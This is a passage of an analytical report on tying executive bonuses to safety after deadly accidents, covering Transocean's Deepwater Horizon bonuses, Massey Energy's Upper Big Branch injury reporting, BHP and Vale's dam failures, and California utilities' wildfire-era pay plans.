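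The committee canceled the executives' 2009 bonus, which would otherwise have been 30.7% of target, according to the proxy statement published with Transocean's *2009 Letter to the Shareholders*. That figure matches the points for overhead costs and new rigs alone, so the committee seems to have set the safety score to zero before canceling the rest. It described this as an "extraordinary action" to give executives more reason to prevent deaths. Treating the 2010 deaths as it had treated those in 2008 would have reduced the 2010 bonus to 28% of target, and treating them as it had in 2009 would have reduced it to nothing.

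There is a case for treating the years differently. The four deaths of 2009 happened within a short period in four parts of the world, which suggests a problem across the company, whereas the nine of 2010 came from one accident on a well that BP controlled. The executives had also spent much of 2010 dealing with the disaster. But when the SEC asked, the company didn't defend the committee's decisions on these grounds. Transocean (2011) conceded in June that the committee "may not have applied its discretion consistently" over the three years.

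The choice of which half to cancel also affected the payout. The half that was kept, the severity rate, was meant to reflect how serious accidents were, and it paid out well above target. Canceling it and keeping TRIR would have left a safety payout of 47.6%. The 2010 plan allowed a death to override the safety measure but did not require it. A fatality gate would have automatically reduced the safety payout to zero.

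### About 3% of the chief executive's pay

The 25% weight applied only to the annual bonus. Newman's package had a salary of $900,000, a target bonus of 100% of salary and a long-term award with a target value of $5.4 million. Half of the award was in share options, and the other half depended on Transocean's shareholder return compared with that of 11 other companies. Neither half had a safety measure. The effective weight of safety was therefore:

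(25% × $900,000) ÷ ($900,000 + $900,000 + $5,400,000) = $225,000 ÷ $7,200,000 = 3.1%

A change of just over 4% in the value of his long-term award would have equaled his entire target safety bonus.

This calculation leaves out the effect of an accident on the share price. The options granted in February 2010 let executives buy shares at $83.32, but by October the shares traded at around $64, so the options had no immediate value. The share award from 2008 paid nothing, because Transocean's return over the three years was in the bottom quarter of its comparison group. The executives probably lost much more through their shares than through the safety measure. A fall in the share price can penalize executives after a disaster, but it gives them little reason to fix a hazard that investors don't know about.

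The committee also made up for some of these losses. In November 2010, seven months after the explosion, it granted three executives special share awards worth $2 million in total, on the sole condition that they stay with the company. The override cost the same three about $105,000. Eric Brown, the top lawyer, lost about $36,000 to the override but received $75,000 for leading the response to the accident. In February 2011 the committee raised Newman's salary to $1.1 million and his long-term award to $6.6 million. It had reasons apart from the accident, since it was worried about losing executives and, by its figures, their pay was 14% to 29% below the market median. Still, it is hard to see a penalty for the worst accident in the company's history in the package as a whole.

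### The gift to the victims' fund

Many news reports immediately set the proxy statement's "best year" claim beside the 11 deaths, including Insurance Journal's *Oil Rig Firm Transocean Awards Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Tragedy* (2011). That article overstated the payment as two-thirds of the total possible safety bonus. The payment was two-thirds of the target, and the maximum was twice the target. On April 4 the company admitted that its wording "may have been insensitive". In *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, Barr (2011) contrasted the payments with the canceled bonuses of 2009 and suggested that the five top executives give back all $898,282 of their 2010 bonuses, less than 5% of the $19.6 million they had earned that year.

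The next day, the five executives pledged their safety bonuses to a fund that Transocean had set up for the families of all 11 victims (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*). The company put the gift at more than $250,000. Newman apologized and called the donation the right thing to do. Figures that Transocean later sent the SEC show that the five safety bonuses came to $335,771 before tax, or 37% of the executives' bonuses for the year. If they gave the full amount, they were left with what they would have received under the committee's 2008 approach, which was nothing for safety and 28% of target for the software.

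### Seven months of letters

In its first letter, on April 29, the SEC (2011) asked Transocean for the basis of the "best year" claim, how the company scored deaths, who had proposed the bonuses, and why 11 deaths had not canceled the whole safety part of the bonus when fewer deaths had led to larger cuts before. Transocean answered most of these questions privately in May, and provided the scores for the Deepwater Horizon and the dollar amounts for each executive. In June the SEC told the company to give shareholders the same information. Transocean refused, arguing that the details were not material to them.

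The SEC repeated its request in August, and two weeks later Transocean agreed to amend its annual report. In November the SEC objected that the first draft still lacked both the record of past injuries and deaths and the comparison between the Deepwater Horizon and the other rigs.

Transocean signed the final version on November 25, almost eight months after the original proxy statement. Its summary of the year no longer called 2010 the best for safety. The document explained the scoring and the override, but it covered only three years of injuries and deaths, so shareholders could not see from it that 2010 had tied for the most deaths since 2000. It reported that severity rates on individual rigs had ranged from zero to 677.7 but did not name the rig with the highest rate.

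The SEC's questions were about disclosure and did not change the bonus. The committee had already settled the plan for 2011. Transocean kept the weight of safety at 25%, whereas BP later doubled its own. Transocean also kept cash flow at 50%, and it replaced the measures for new rigs and software with goals for customers, staff and execution.

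## Mining companies: Massey Energy and pay deductions for deaths

On April 5, 2010, two weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the deadliest American coal mine disaster in 40 years. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, the largest coal producer in Appalachia. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had earned millions of dollars for 2009, partly for a record low injury rate that later turned out to be wrong. Massey's injury measure did not count deaths. Other mining companies cut bonuses when people die, some by a fixed rule and some by judging each case.

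### What Blankenship's pay depended on

Blankenship negotiated his pay separately from the other executives. Massey Energy's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2010) describes two kinds of performance pay for 2009. He could earn an annual bonus, with a target of $900,000 and a maximum of $2.25 million, and a large award of units, each payable in cash at the price of one Massey share. Both depended on a single year's results. The weights below are percentages.

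| Measure | 2009 bonus | 2009 units | 2010 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before interest and taxes | 15 | 50 | 21.25 |
| Tons of coal produced and sold | 15 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Productivity of mining machines and crews | 10 | 30 | 10.5 |
| Cash cost per ton | – | – | 10.5 |
| Injury rate | 10 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Environmental violations | 10 | – | 10.5 |
| Contracts fulfilled | 15 | – | 10.5 |
| Staff turnover, diversity and succession | 25 | – | 15.75 |

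Cost per ton became a separate measure only in 2010, but it had always affected profit. Profit and output together had a weight of 90% in the units, which were worth far more than the bonus.

The injury measure was the rate of "non-fatal days lost", which is the number of accidents that keep a miner off work per 200,000 hours worked, not the number of days missed. Blankenship earned half the planned amount if the rate stayed the same, the full amount if it fell by 1%, and the maximum if it fell by 2%. Massey's employees worked about 18.5 million hours in 2010. If the hours in 2008 were similar, that year's rate of 1.93 meant roughly 180 injuries, so about four fewer would have raised his payout from half the planned amount to the maximum.

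Massey reported a 13.9% fall in its injury rate. The injury measure paid out at its maximum, contributing $225,000 to the chief executive's bonus of $1,278,000. He also earned units worth $9.7 million. If the committee divided the units according to the weights in the table, the injury rate accounted for about $2 million of that. On this estimate, a measure with a 10% weight produced a fifth of his performance pay for the year, because profit barely reached its threshold and output missed its own. Safety had a much larger effect on his pay than on that of Transocean's chief executive, for whom its effective weight was about 3%.

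His total pay for 2009 was $17.8 million, $6.8 million more than the year before. WVIA (2010) contrasted the raise with the safety record of some Massey mines, where violations and injuries far exceeded national rates. The board also offered him a new contract, signed by the chair of its compensation committee on December 30, 2009, that raised his target bonus to $1.5 million (Foglesong, 2009). A week earlier, a Massey subsidiary had pleaded guilty to ten criminal violations over a 2006 fire that killed two men at its Aracoma mine.

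### The record low injury rate

Schmidt (2010), in *Massey gets safe*, reported the company's announcement of a rate of 1.67 for 2009, which beat the previous record of 1.93 set in 2008. The average for American bituminous coal mines in 2008 was 2.95. A year later, in its report on pay for 2010, Massey Energy (2011) gave the 2009 rate as 2.33, or 40% higher than the figure it had announced. Measured against the published rate for 2008, that would have been an increase of 21%, and the injury measure would have paid nothing. (The 2008 rate may have been too low as well.)

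Part of the difference could be innocent, for example if some miners hurt late in 2009 lost working days only after the company had calculated the rate. But the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) audited Upper Big Branch's records after the explosion and concluded that the mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company reported. *Report of Investigation*, by Page, Watkins and colleagues, gives the mine's rates before and after the audit.

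| Year | All US underground bituminous mines | Reported by the mine | After the audit | Audited rate as a multiple of the national rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4.79 | 5.55 | 5.55 | 1.2 |
| 2007 | 4.74 | 2.41 | 2.89 | 0.6 |
| 2008 | 4.26 | 6.07 | 11.50 | 2.7 |
| 2009 | 4.04 | 5.81 | 10.24 | 2.5 |
| 2010 | 3.58 | 4.16 | 5.82 | 1.6 |

Even the reported figures for 2008 and 2009 were more than 40% above the national rate, so Massey's head office could see without an audit that this mine was worse than most. But Blankenship's bonus used one rate for the whole company, which diluted the result from any single mine. The mine's injury rate in the table also fell in 2010, the year 29 people died there, because the rate leaves out deaths.

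Upper Big Branch alone can't explain the change in the company's rate. At 18.5 million hours a year, the difference between 1.67 and 2.33 is about 60 injuries. The audit added 4.43 injuries per 200,000 hours at Upper Big Branch, so the mine would have needed almost 1,400 full-time workers to account for all 60. Massey's 84 mines averaged about 110 workers each. NPR's *Feds Still Finding Problems at Old Massey Mines* (2011) refers to false reporting at some of Massey's other mines.

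None of this proves that anyone hid injuries to raise Blankenship's pay. Mine managers had other reasons to hide them, such as avoiding inspectors' attention. But when a plan pays the maximum for a 2% improvement, leaving out a handful of injuries can raise the bonus, and Massey had no ready way to correct the payment. Its clawback policy applied only if the company restated the financial results behind a bonus and the executive had engaged in intentional misconduct, so it did not cover a restated injury rate.

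### Pressure to keep producing

The explosion began at the longwall, where a machine with rotating drums shears coal from a long underground face. Worn cutting bits and missing water sprays probably let a spark ignite a small pocket of methane. The methane set off coal dust that had built up through the mine, and the dust explosion killed men almost a mile away. Miners prevent such explosions by spreading crushed stone, called rock dust, over the coal dust to keep it from burning.

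MSHA concluded that the company had "promoted and enforced a workplace culture that valued production over safety". When a foreman stopped work to repair the ventilation, a witness overheard the president of the Massey subsidiary that ran the mine threaten to get rid of the whole crew unless they started producing coal. Another foreman was suspended after delaying production by an hour or two for safety repairs. Managers had staff warn the miners underground when inspectors arrived. They also recorded some hazards in an internal production book but not in the book that inspectors and miners could read. For about four years before the explosion, MSHA received no safety complaints from underground, although it had an anonymous hotline.

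GIIP, the panel that West Virginia's governor appointed to investigate, found that the mine's examiners asked for rock dust along the conveyor belts 561 times in the 26 days before the explosion. The records show that the crew spread it 65 times. Rock dust cost $28 a ton. The crew was small, its equipment often failed, and its members were regularly sent to do other jobs.

Those records contained a leading indicator that would have shown the danger weeks in advance, but Blankenship's pay plan had no such measure. The plan tracked environmental violations but not safety violations, even though federal inspectors ordered miners out of parts of Upper Big Branch 48 times in 2009, nearly 19 times the national rate. A measure based on inspections could still have missed hazards. Several state inspectors judged the rock dusting adequate by eye, but laboratory tests after the explosion found that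 most samples violated the federal standard.

It is hard to tell how much of the pressure came from the pay plan. Blankenship also owned about 360,000 Massey shares, worth some $15 million at the end of 2009, which gave him a reason to want more coal whatever his bonus measured. But the plan added to that incentive by directly rewarding longwall productivity, and the company's longwalls beat the maximum on that measure in 2009.

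### Bonuses for the year of the explosion

Massey lost $166.6 million in 2010, and Blankenship resigned in December. His retirement agreement entitled him to a bonus based on estimated results, which came to $669,251, or 45% of target. He earned it for coal sold, contracts fulfilled, surface mining productivity, workforce diversity and fewer environmental violations. He received nothing for the injury measure, but only because non-fatal injuries rose to 2.74 per 200,000 hours. If they had fallen by 3%, he would have earned the maximum for safety despite the 29 deaths. The agreement's bonus terms listed one reason to reduce the payment, poor succession planning, and limited that reduction to 5% of the maximum.

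The other executives' plans left a quarter of the target bonus to the committee's discretion. Chris Adkins, the chief operating officer, missed the profit target and all six of his own, including the one for injuries. The committee awarded him the maximum for the discretionary part, $227,500, which was half his target bonus. It also awarded three others the maximum and gave the finance chief 75% of it. The five payments totaled $745,000.

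The committee said that the executives had done exemplary work, that factors beyond their control had hurt the results, and that competitors might hire them away. Massey said that tougher enforcement by inspectors after the explosion had significantly hurt its productivity and financial results. The payments therefore partly compensated executives for a consequence of the disaster. Massey's committee used its discretion to raise pay after deaths, unlike the committees at BP and Transocean, which cut it.

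In 2015 a federal jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor. He received a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, which was slightly more than the part of his 2009 bonus tied to the injury rate.

### BHP and Vale after their dam failures

When people die, some large mining companies cut bonuses by a fixed rule, such as a fatality gate, and others let the committee decide the amount. BHP, the Australian mining company, used judgment after a dam collapsed in Brazil in November 2015. The dam held tailings, the wet waste left after processing ore, at an iron ore mine run by Samarco, a joint venture owned equally by BHP and the Brazilian company Vale. The flood killed 19 people, including villagers living below the dam.

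BHP's bonus formula took little account of the Samarco disaster. Sheehan's *No performance pay for Andrew Mackenzie at BHP Billiton* reports that the chief executive's scorecard for the 2016 financial year came to 58% of target. On safety, the company noted that no one had died at operations it controlled. That count excluded the Samarco victims because Samarco had its own management. Financial performance was $1.4 billion against a target of $1.6 billion, on a measure that excluded commodity prices, exchange rates and one-off items.

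The committee reduced the bonus to zero. According to Engineering News' *BHP CEO Mackenzie's bonus axed after fatal Samarco dam failure* (2016), Mackenzie could have earned up to $4 million. The decision cost him less than that, because the formula had produced far less than the maximum. If the target was two-thirds of the maximum, a common ratio, the formula's result of 58% of target was roughly $1.5 million. Other senior executives also had their bonuses reduced.

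Mackenzie's total pay fell from $4.58 million to $2.24 million. Fortune's *BHP CEO's Salary Was Cut in Half After the Samarco Disaster* (2016) has a misleading title, because his salary stayed at $1.7 million. He lost his performance pay, including the long-term award. BHP called the dam failure a key consideration but also cited falling commodity prices, so not all of the drop was a penalty for Samarco.

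The idea of a zero bonus came partly from Mackenzie himself. *BHP boss Andrew Mackenzie a rarity in big business* (Glasgow and Lacy, 2016) reports that he approached the committee's chair, Carolyn Hewson, in the weeks before the decision and asked for no bonus. BHP's pay report confirms that he had indicated a zero would be appropriate. Transocean's chief executive had also proposed the cut to his own safety bonus. It is unclear what either committee would have done if the chief executive had wanted the money.

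Vale had a second and much worse dam failure in January 2019, this time at one of its own mines, near Brumadinho. It killed 270 people, most of them Vale employees or contractors. Within days, the board suspended executives' variable pay. The board could act before investigators had established the cause because a suspension, unlike a final deduction, can be lifted.

### A fixed deduction or a judgment

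The Massey and BHP cases show how much a bonus can depend on the wording of a rule. The table below applies two simple, hypothetical rules to each chief executive's bonus. The first is a gate that cancels the safety part of the bonus after any death at an operation the company controls. The second cuts the whole bonus by 10% for each such death, counting contractors as well as employees.

| | Blankenship, 2010 | Mackenzie, 2016 |
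|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 29, at Massey's own mine | 19, at a half-owned joint venture |
| Bonus by formula | $669,251 | about $1.5 million |
| With the gate | $669,251 | about $1.5 million |
| With 10% off per death | $0 | about $1.5 million |
| Bonus actually paid | $669,251 | $0 |

The gate would not have cost Blankenship anything, because the injury measure had already paid zero. The 10% rule would have taken his whole bonus, and no committee could have overridden it. Neither rule would have reduced Mackenzie's pay, because BHP did not control Samarco, so a committee could take the 19 deaths there into account only by using its own judgment.

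A rule could cover joint ventures, but the company would then have to decide how much of each death to attribute to an owner with half the shares and no direct control of the site. Mines also use many contractors, often for dangerous work. If a rule counts only employees, as Transocean's severity rate did, a company can protect its executives' bonuses by hiring another firm to do that work, without making anyone safer. A committee with discretion can choose whether to count contractors and villagers whom the formula leaves out.

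A fixed deduction also stops working once the bonus is gone. Under the 10% rule, ten deaths would eliminate the bonus, so the other 260 deaths at Brumadinho would bring no further penalty. Smaller deductions would keep part of the bonus at stake after more deaths, but they would also lower the penalty for the first. The 10% rule is better suited to most fatal mine accidents, which kill one or two people. GIIP counted 23 deaths at Massey's mines in the decade before Upper Big Branch, so the rule would have cost Blankenship nearly a quarter of his bonus in an average year. It would not have affected his 2009 units, which were worth more than seven times the bonus.

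One advantage of basing pay on deaths rather than injuries is that deaths are much harder to hide. Massey's mine could leave half its accidents out of its reports, but it could hardly have left out deaths. But deaths are few, and luck often determines whether a falling rock kills a miner or misses by a foot. Companies that prefer judgment to a formula argue that a committee can allow for luck by asking what went wrong and who could have prevented it. BHP could also defend its formula by arguing that a scorecard should measure what executives control, and that the committee can consider the wider consequences afterward. BHP said the zero bonus matched the experience of shareholders and the interests of others the company affected.

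Critics can reply that "control" is easy to define too narrowly, since executives decide which joint ventures to enter and how closely to supervise them. Massey's committee also relied on the idea of control when it rewarded executives who had missed their targets, although MSHA found that the explosion was entirely preventable and that the company's own practices were its root cause. Without a rule, the outcome depends on who sits on the committee and whether the chief executive volunteers to give up the money.

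Blankenship defended Massey by saying its deaths were "about average" for a large producer working in difficult underground conditions. GIIP answered with a study by American University's reporting workshop, which found that Massey mined 17.5 million tons of coal per death from 2000 to 2009, against 296 million at Peabody Energy, the country's largest producer. The comparison is unfair to Massey, because Peabody gets most of its coal from huge surface mines, which need far fewer workers per ton and are less dangerous. Deaths per hour worked underground would be a better test. The audited injury rate at Upper Big Branch, the mine that exploded, does allow a fair comparison. In 2009 it was two and a half times the national rate for underground mines, which does not support Blankenship's claim for that mine.

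## California's electric utilities: executive pay under wildfire law

BP, Transocean and Massey set their own terms for tying executive pay to safety, but in California a state agency reviews the large electric utilities' executive pay plans every year. A utility needs an approved plan to get legal protection that can be worth billions of dollars if its equipment starts a fire.

The state stepped in after a series of disasters, most of them involving Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. Its power lines started many of the wildfires that burned northern California in 2017. Another started the Camp Fire in November 2018, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. California courts can hold a utility liable for fire damage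 even if it was not negligent, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing tens of billions of dollars in possible claims. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the utilities, later approved penalties of more than $1.9 billion for the safety lapses behind the fires, according to RTO Insider's *CPUC, PG&E Agree to Record $1.9B in Penalties*.

### What the law requires, and what a utility gains

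*Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019), which the governor approved that July, set up a fund of about $21 billion, financed by shareholders and customers, to pay for damage from fires that utilities cause. The law also added section 8389 to the state's Public Utilities Code. Under that section, a utility can apply each year for a certificate, and two of the seven conditions concern executive pay.

According to FindLaw's text of the law, current as of January 2026, a utility's incentive pay must promote safety as a priority and support the company's financial stability, using "measurable and enforceable" metrics. New or amended contracts must also strictly limit guaranteed cash, base most pay on objective results, and keep perks to a minimum. A significant part of pay must depend on long-term performance, and executives must wait at least three years to receive it.

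The section sets no minimum weight for safety. It allows but does not require a plan to tie all incentive pay to safety, and to deny all of it if the utility causes a catastrophic wildfire that kills someone. Neither PG&E nor Southern California Edison (SCE), the state's two largest electric utilities, went that far in its 2025 plan.

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety) reviews the plans and approves the structure of executive pay, but not the actual salaries. Energy Safety (2023) explained that the CPUC presumes a utility with a certificate acted reasonably when deciding, after a fire, whether the utility must repay the fund for the damage. Critics must first raise serious doubt before the utility has to prove that it acted prudently, which a utility without a certificate must do from the start. The certificate also limits how much the shareholders may have to repay.

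The pay rules have barely changed since 2019. In December 2020 the Wildfire Safety Division (2020), the CPUC unit that then reviewed the plans, quoted the safety wording still in force now. Later amendments replaced the division with Energy Safety, renumbered the conditions and shortened the name "safety certification" to "certificate". In May 2026 Energy Safety proposed new guidelines for designing and submitting the plans.

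Energy Safety's *Executive Compensation* page lists only one rejection, of the 2021 plan from Bear Valley Electric Service, a small mountain utility. The state rejected the plan after the CPUC's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, had commented on it, and approved a revised version four months later.

A bigger weakness is that approval can come well into the year the plan covers. PG&E's came in July 2022, September 2023 and December 2025. By December 2025, executives had already done nearly all the work the 2025 bonus was supposed to influence. PG&E had also granted its 2025 share awards in March, a month before Energy Safety adopted that year's guidelines. The review can still affect a plan in advance, since a company that wants its certificate will try to propose something the agency will accept.

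### PG&E's 2025 bonus

PG&E's *Joint Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the full scorecard for 2025. Safety counted for 60%. In the table, a point is 1% of the target bonus, and each measure could earn up to twice its weight.

| Measure | Type | Weight | Target | Maximum | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire ignitions in high-risk areas | Harm | 25 | 1.16 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 27.5 |
| Inspections and tree work that pass a quality check (index) | Precaution | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.98 | 19.8 |
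| Gas pipes damaged by digging | Harm | 5 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 10 |
| Nuclear plant safety and reliability | Mixed | 5 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Availability of dam outlets | Precaution | 5 | 97.5% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 10 |
| Serious injuries | Harm | 10 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Customers with five or more outages | – | 5 | 506,497 | 490,992 | 420,005 | 10 |
| Customer satisfaction | – | 5 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
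| Core earnings per share | – | 20 | $1.48 | $1.50 | $1.50 | 40 |
| Operating cash flow | – | 10 | $9.3 billion | $10.7 billion | $8.7 billion | 7.9 |
| Total | | 100 | | | | 139 |

The ignition measure is the number of fires per 100,000 miles of power line, counting only those that start in dangerous weather and spread more than a meter from where they began. The serious injuries are those that threaten a worker's life or cause permanent loss, such as an amputation.

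Patricia Poppe, the parent company's chief executive, had a target bonus of $2.1 million and received $2.92 million. The three measures of harm together earned 94% of their target points, while the two measures of precautions earned 199%, close to the maximum. These results cover only one year, but the difference makes sense because a company has much more control over how many inspections pass a quality check than over whether a branch hits a wire on a windy day.

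Two people, a contractor and a member of the public, died in accidents that triggered a gate on the injury measure, reducing its score to zero. The count of four serious injuries was on target and would otherwise have earned 10 points. The lost points reduced Poppe's bonus by $210,000. Core earnings were two cents per share above target, which added $420,000 to her bonus. Core earnings exclude several fire-related costs, including PG&E's contributions to the state wildfire fund, much as BP's "underlying" profit excluded the cost of its oil spill. With all costs included, PG&E earned $1.18 per share.

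Under a second gate, the ignition measure scores zero if a fire started by PG&E's equipment kills anyone, or damages or destroys more than 500 buildings. In 2025 a zero would have taken away 27.5 points, but Poppe would still have received 111.5% of her target bonus after a deadly fire unless the compensation committee had used its discretion to pay less.

### Targets in the long-term award

PG&E's long-term award also depends partly on two safety precautions, system hardening (such as burying power lines) and repairs in areas with a high fire risk. A third measure is the average time customers spend without power. In the award for 2023 to 2025, PG&E's results exceeded the maximum on all three measures by a clear margin.

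| Measure | Target, 2023–25 | Maximum, 2023–25 | Result | Target, 2025–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System hardening | 84% | 88% | 97.2% | 97% |
| Repairs in high-risk areas | 77% | 85% | 90.4% | 88% |
| Average outage time (minutes) | 238.2 | 230.8 | 223.7 | 257.3 |

Results so far above the maximum suggest that the targets were too easy, although they could also mean that PG&E did far more work than anyone expected. PG&E says its committee checks each goal against past results, forecasts and industry benchmarks. For the 2025 award, PG&E raised both safety targets, the one for hardening by a large amount, but loosened the target for outages. If the definition is the same, PG&E could let average outage time rise 15% from its latest result and still meet the new target.

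The award as a whole paid 130% of target, although the part tied to shareholder return paid nothing because PG&E ranked near the bottom of its comparison group. The company blamed the Eaton fire of January 2025, which burned outside its territory and lowered the share prices of California utilities. For the 2025 award, it replaced the single three-year score for shareholder return with an average of three one-year scores, so that the January drop would affect only one of them. It went back to a single three-year score for 2026.

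### The same law but very different weights

Edison International's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) describes pay at SCE and its parent company. Safety has a similar weight in Edison's annual bonus to the one it has in PG&E's, but Edison's long-term award has no safety measure, so safety counts for much less of total pay at Edison than at PG&E.

| Executive, 2025 | Safety weight in bonus | Safety weight in long-term award | Effective weight |
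|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia Poppe, chief executive, PG&E Corporation | 60% | 28% | 30% |
| Sumeet Singh, chief operating officer, PG&E's utility | 60% | 28% | 28% |
| Pedro Pizarro, chief executive, Edison International | 50% | 0% | 7% |
| Steven Powell, chief executive, SCE | 55% | 0% | 10% |

(PG&E's 28% comes from a 40% weight in performance shares, which make up 70% of the long-term award.)

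The higher figures at PG&E result more from its bankruptcy than from the 2019 law. When the CPUC approved PG&E's plan to leave bankruptcy, it required the company to include safety and customer measures in its long-term awards. Section 8389 requires only that long-term pay reflect the company's performance and value, so Edison can comply with shares and options that depend on profit and the share price. Without the CPUC's condition, Poppe's effective weight would be about 8%, close to Pizarro's.

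Edison argues that share awards already give executives a strong reason to prevent fires, because a fire can cause the share price to collapse. The 2025 fire partly supports this argument, because executives' outstanding awards lost nearly 40% of their value between the day before the fire and February 2026.

Edison's safety weight is also slightly overstated, because its "safety and resiliency" category includes cybersecurity and 5 points for carrying out a $7 billion investment program. Fire ignitions have a weight of only 6%, compared with 25% at PG&E. Most of the other safety points are for precautions such as covering bare wires, trimming trees and inspecting lines.

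The law seems to have had some influence on the bonus. The weight of safety and resiliency goals rose from 10% in 2018 to 30% in 2019, 45% in 2020 and 55% at SCE from 2022. But the 2018 fires probably explain the first increase, since the law did not pass until July 2019.

### Edison's bonuses after the Eaton fire

On January 7, 2025, during a severe windstorm, a fire started near SCE's transmission towers above Altadena, a suburb of Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and damaged or destroyed more than 10,000 buildings, according to Bloomberg's *Edison Slashing Top Executive Bonuses After Deadly LA Fire* (2026). By March 2026 Edison accepted that its equipment was probably involved. In August the county fire department concluded that glowing material had fallen from SCE's towers into dry vegetation (Law360, *Edison Equip. Sparked Eaton Fire, LA County Report Finds*). Pizarro responded that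 the exact cause might never be known (Stone, 2026, *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked*).

For the year of the fire, the bonus formula produced 140% of target at the parent company and 143% at SCE. The committee had set the goals in February 2025, a month after the fire. SCE recorded 29 ignitions in high-risk areas against a target of 37, which earned the maximum score. If the company included the Eaton fire in that count, it was only one of the 29. Another goal was to notify customers before and during deliberate power shutoffs. In January, 95% of affected customers got a notice once the shutoff began, below the 96% minimum. SCE reached 100% for the rest of the year and earned the full target score.

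The plan also allowed deductions for certain events, including serious injuries to the public caused by a system failure. The committee recorded no such event and made no deduction. It may have been waiting for the official finding on the cause. A deduction could also have looked like an admission in the lawsuits against the company, although Edison does not give this as a reason.

The committee instead used its discretion to cut the bonuses of Pizarro, Powell and SCE's chief operating officer by about 40%, and those of some other SCE executives by about 20%. Pizarro's bonus fell by $1.07 million to $1.61 million. The committee did not cut the bonuses of the finance chief and the top lawyer of the parent company.

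Edison said the cut reflected the effect of the fires on local communities and was not a judgment on anyone's performance. The committee said it believed SCE could show it had acted as a reasonable utility would. It also took into account how much the three executives had already lost on their shares. Pizarro supported the decision, and Pasadena Now quotes him as saying it reflected "what the community's been through". Edison had cut pay because of a wildfire only once before, after the 2018 Woolsey fire, when some executives lost their whole bonus.

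The amount of pay an executive loses after a deadly fire depends heavily on who writes the rule. If Edison had copied PG&E's gate, its ignition measure would have scored zero and Pizarro would have lost about $230,000, far less than the committee took. If Edison had adopted the strictest option in section 8389, he would have lost his entire $2.68 million bonus and his long-term award for the year.

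Petersen reported in *Edison executive pay soars despite devastating Eaton fire* that Pizarro's total pay nevertheless rose by 20%, to about $16.6 million. The total is correct but somewhat misleading, because nearly all of the increase came from a higher pension valuation and from personal security, which Edison expanded partly because of the risks to executives after the fires. Without those two items, his pay rose by 1.4%. The pay cut is still hard to see in the total, because his reduced bonus was only $189,000 less than his 2024 bonus, and the board had increased his long-term award by about $346,000 seven weeks after the fire.

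For the 2025 award, the committee also moved the start of the three-year period for measuring shareholder return from the usual January 1 to March 1, by which time the share price had fallen. Edison had a reasonable argument for the change, since under the old method the low price would have given executives almost six times as many shares, with roughly a 90% chance of paying nothing and a small chance of a very large payout. The new start date avoided this, but it also meant that the fall in the share price after the fire did not count against the new award.

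### What shareholders, customers and politicians said

Shareholders have mostly approved of both plans. In 2025 advisory votes, Edison's executive pay won 91.9% support and PG&E's won more than 95%. Edison's vote came three months after the Eaton fire but concerned pay for 2024. In 2026 a shareholder proposed requiring Edison's executives to keep more of their shares. PRI's *Executives To Retain Significant Stock at Edison International* sets out the argument for the proposal, citing federal lawsuits that seek $77 million from SCE over that fire and another. The board opposed the proposal, pointing to its existing share ownership rules.

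Groups that represent customers have objected more to the legal protection than to the bonuses. Petersen (2026), in *Wildfire victims decry state law protecting utilities from cost of disasters*, reported that SCE expected to pay little or none of the Eaton fire's damage costs, partly because of state laws. Fire victims and consumer advocates told state officials that these laws had gone too far. Mark Toney, head of the Utility Reform Network (TURN), a customer group, called a permanent cap on shareholders' liability "completely unacceptable", according to TURN. This matters for executive pay because approval of the pay plan helps a utility qualify for the protection. Edison's defense of share awards also depends on shareholders bearing the cost of fires, and they bear less of it when the state fund pays more.

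Executive bonuses became a political issue in August 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom criticized utilities for paying them after fires that their equipment had started (Baustin's *Newsom says wildfire liability ‘status quo doesn’t work,’ slams utility CEO bonuses* (2026)). His office was preparing a bill to reduce the utilities' liability costs, but he dropped most of that plan later that month in a compromise with legislative leaders (LAist's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal* (2026)). ABC7 San Francisco's report on the compromise, *New bill holding utilities responsible for CA wildfires advances* (2026), quotes a demand that chief executives "feel the pain" when their companies' equipment causes a fire.

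Lawmakers then stalled the bill because they thought it did too little for victims (Austin, 2026, *California lawmakers stall Newsom's wildfire liability bill*). The legislature had still not acted at the end of October, and Pizarro was warning that a delay into 2027 would be costly (DiGangi, 2026, *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’*).

### Are the utilities starting fewer fires?

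PG&E reports four years in a row without a major fire, from 2022 to 2025. It has buried more than 1,200 miles of power lines in the areas with the highest fire risk. Edison International (2026) says that SCE has installed more than 7,000 miles of covered wire, over 90% of its planned program, and that this reduces the risk of ignition. Burying and covering lines both make it harder for a fallen branch to start a fire, so some of the improvement is probably real.

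It is much harder to say whether the pay rules caused it. To get a certificate, a utility must also have an approved wildfire plan and carry it out, so SCE and PG&E would have had to do much of this work whatever their bonuses measured. They also earn a regulated return on network investments, which gives them a financial reason to bury or cover lines even without a bonus. The law applied to all of California's large utilities at once, so the state has no similar companies to compare them with.

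A utility can lower its ignition count by cutting power to more customers on windy days, even if its equipment is no safer, because a line with no current is very unlikely to start a fire. These shutoffs do prevent fires, but the outages harm customers. PG&E's outage measures should discourage excessive shutoffs, but they exclude the days with the most severe disruption, when large shutoffs are most likely.

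Weather matters too. Edison International's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) attributes the rapid spread of the January fires to high winds, low humidity and dry vegetation. PG&E partly adjusts its ignition rate for the weather, but SCE uses an unadjusted count, which should fall in a mild or wet year. Chance also has a large effect on such small numbers. If SCE's lines averaged 37 ignitions a year, chance alone would bring the count to 29 or lower, enough for the maximum score, in about one year in nine.

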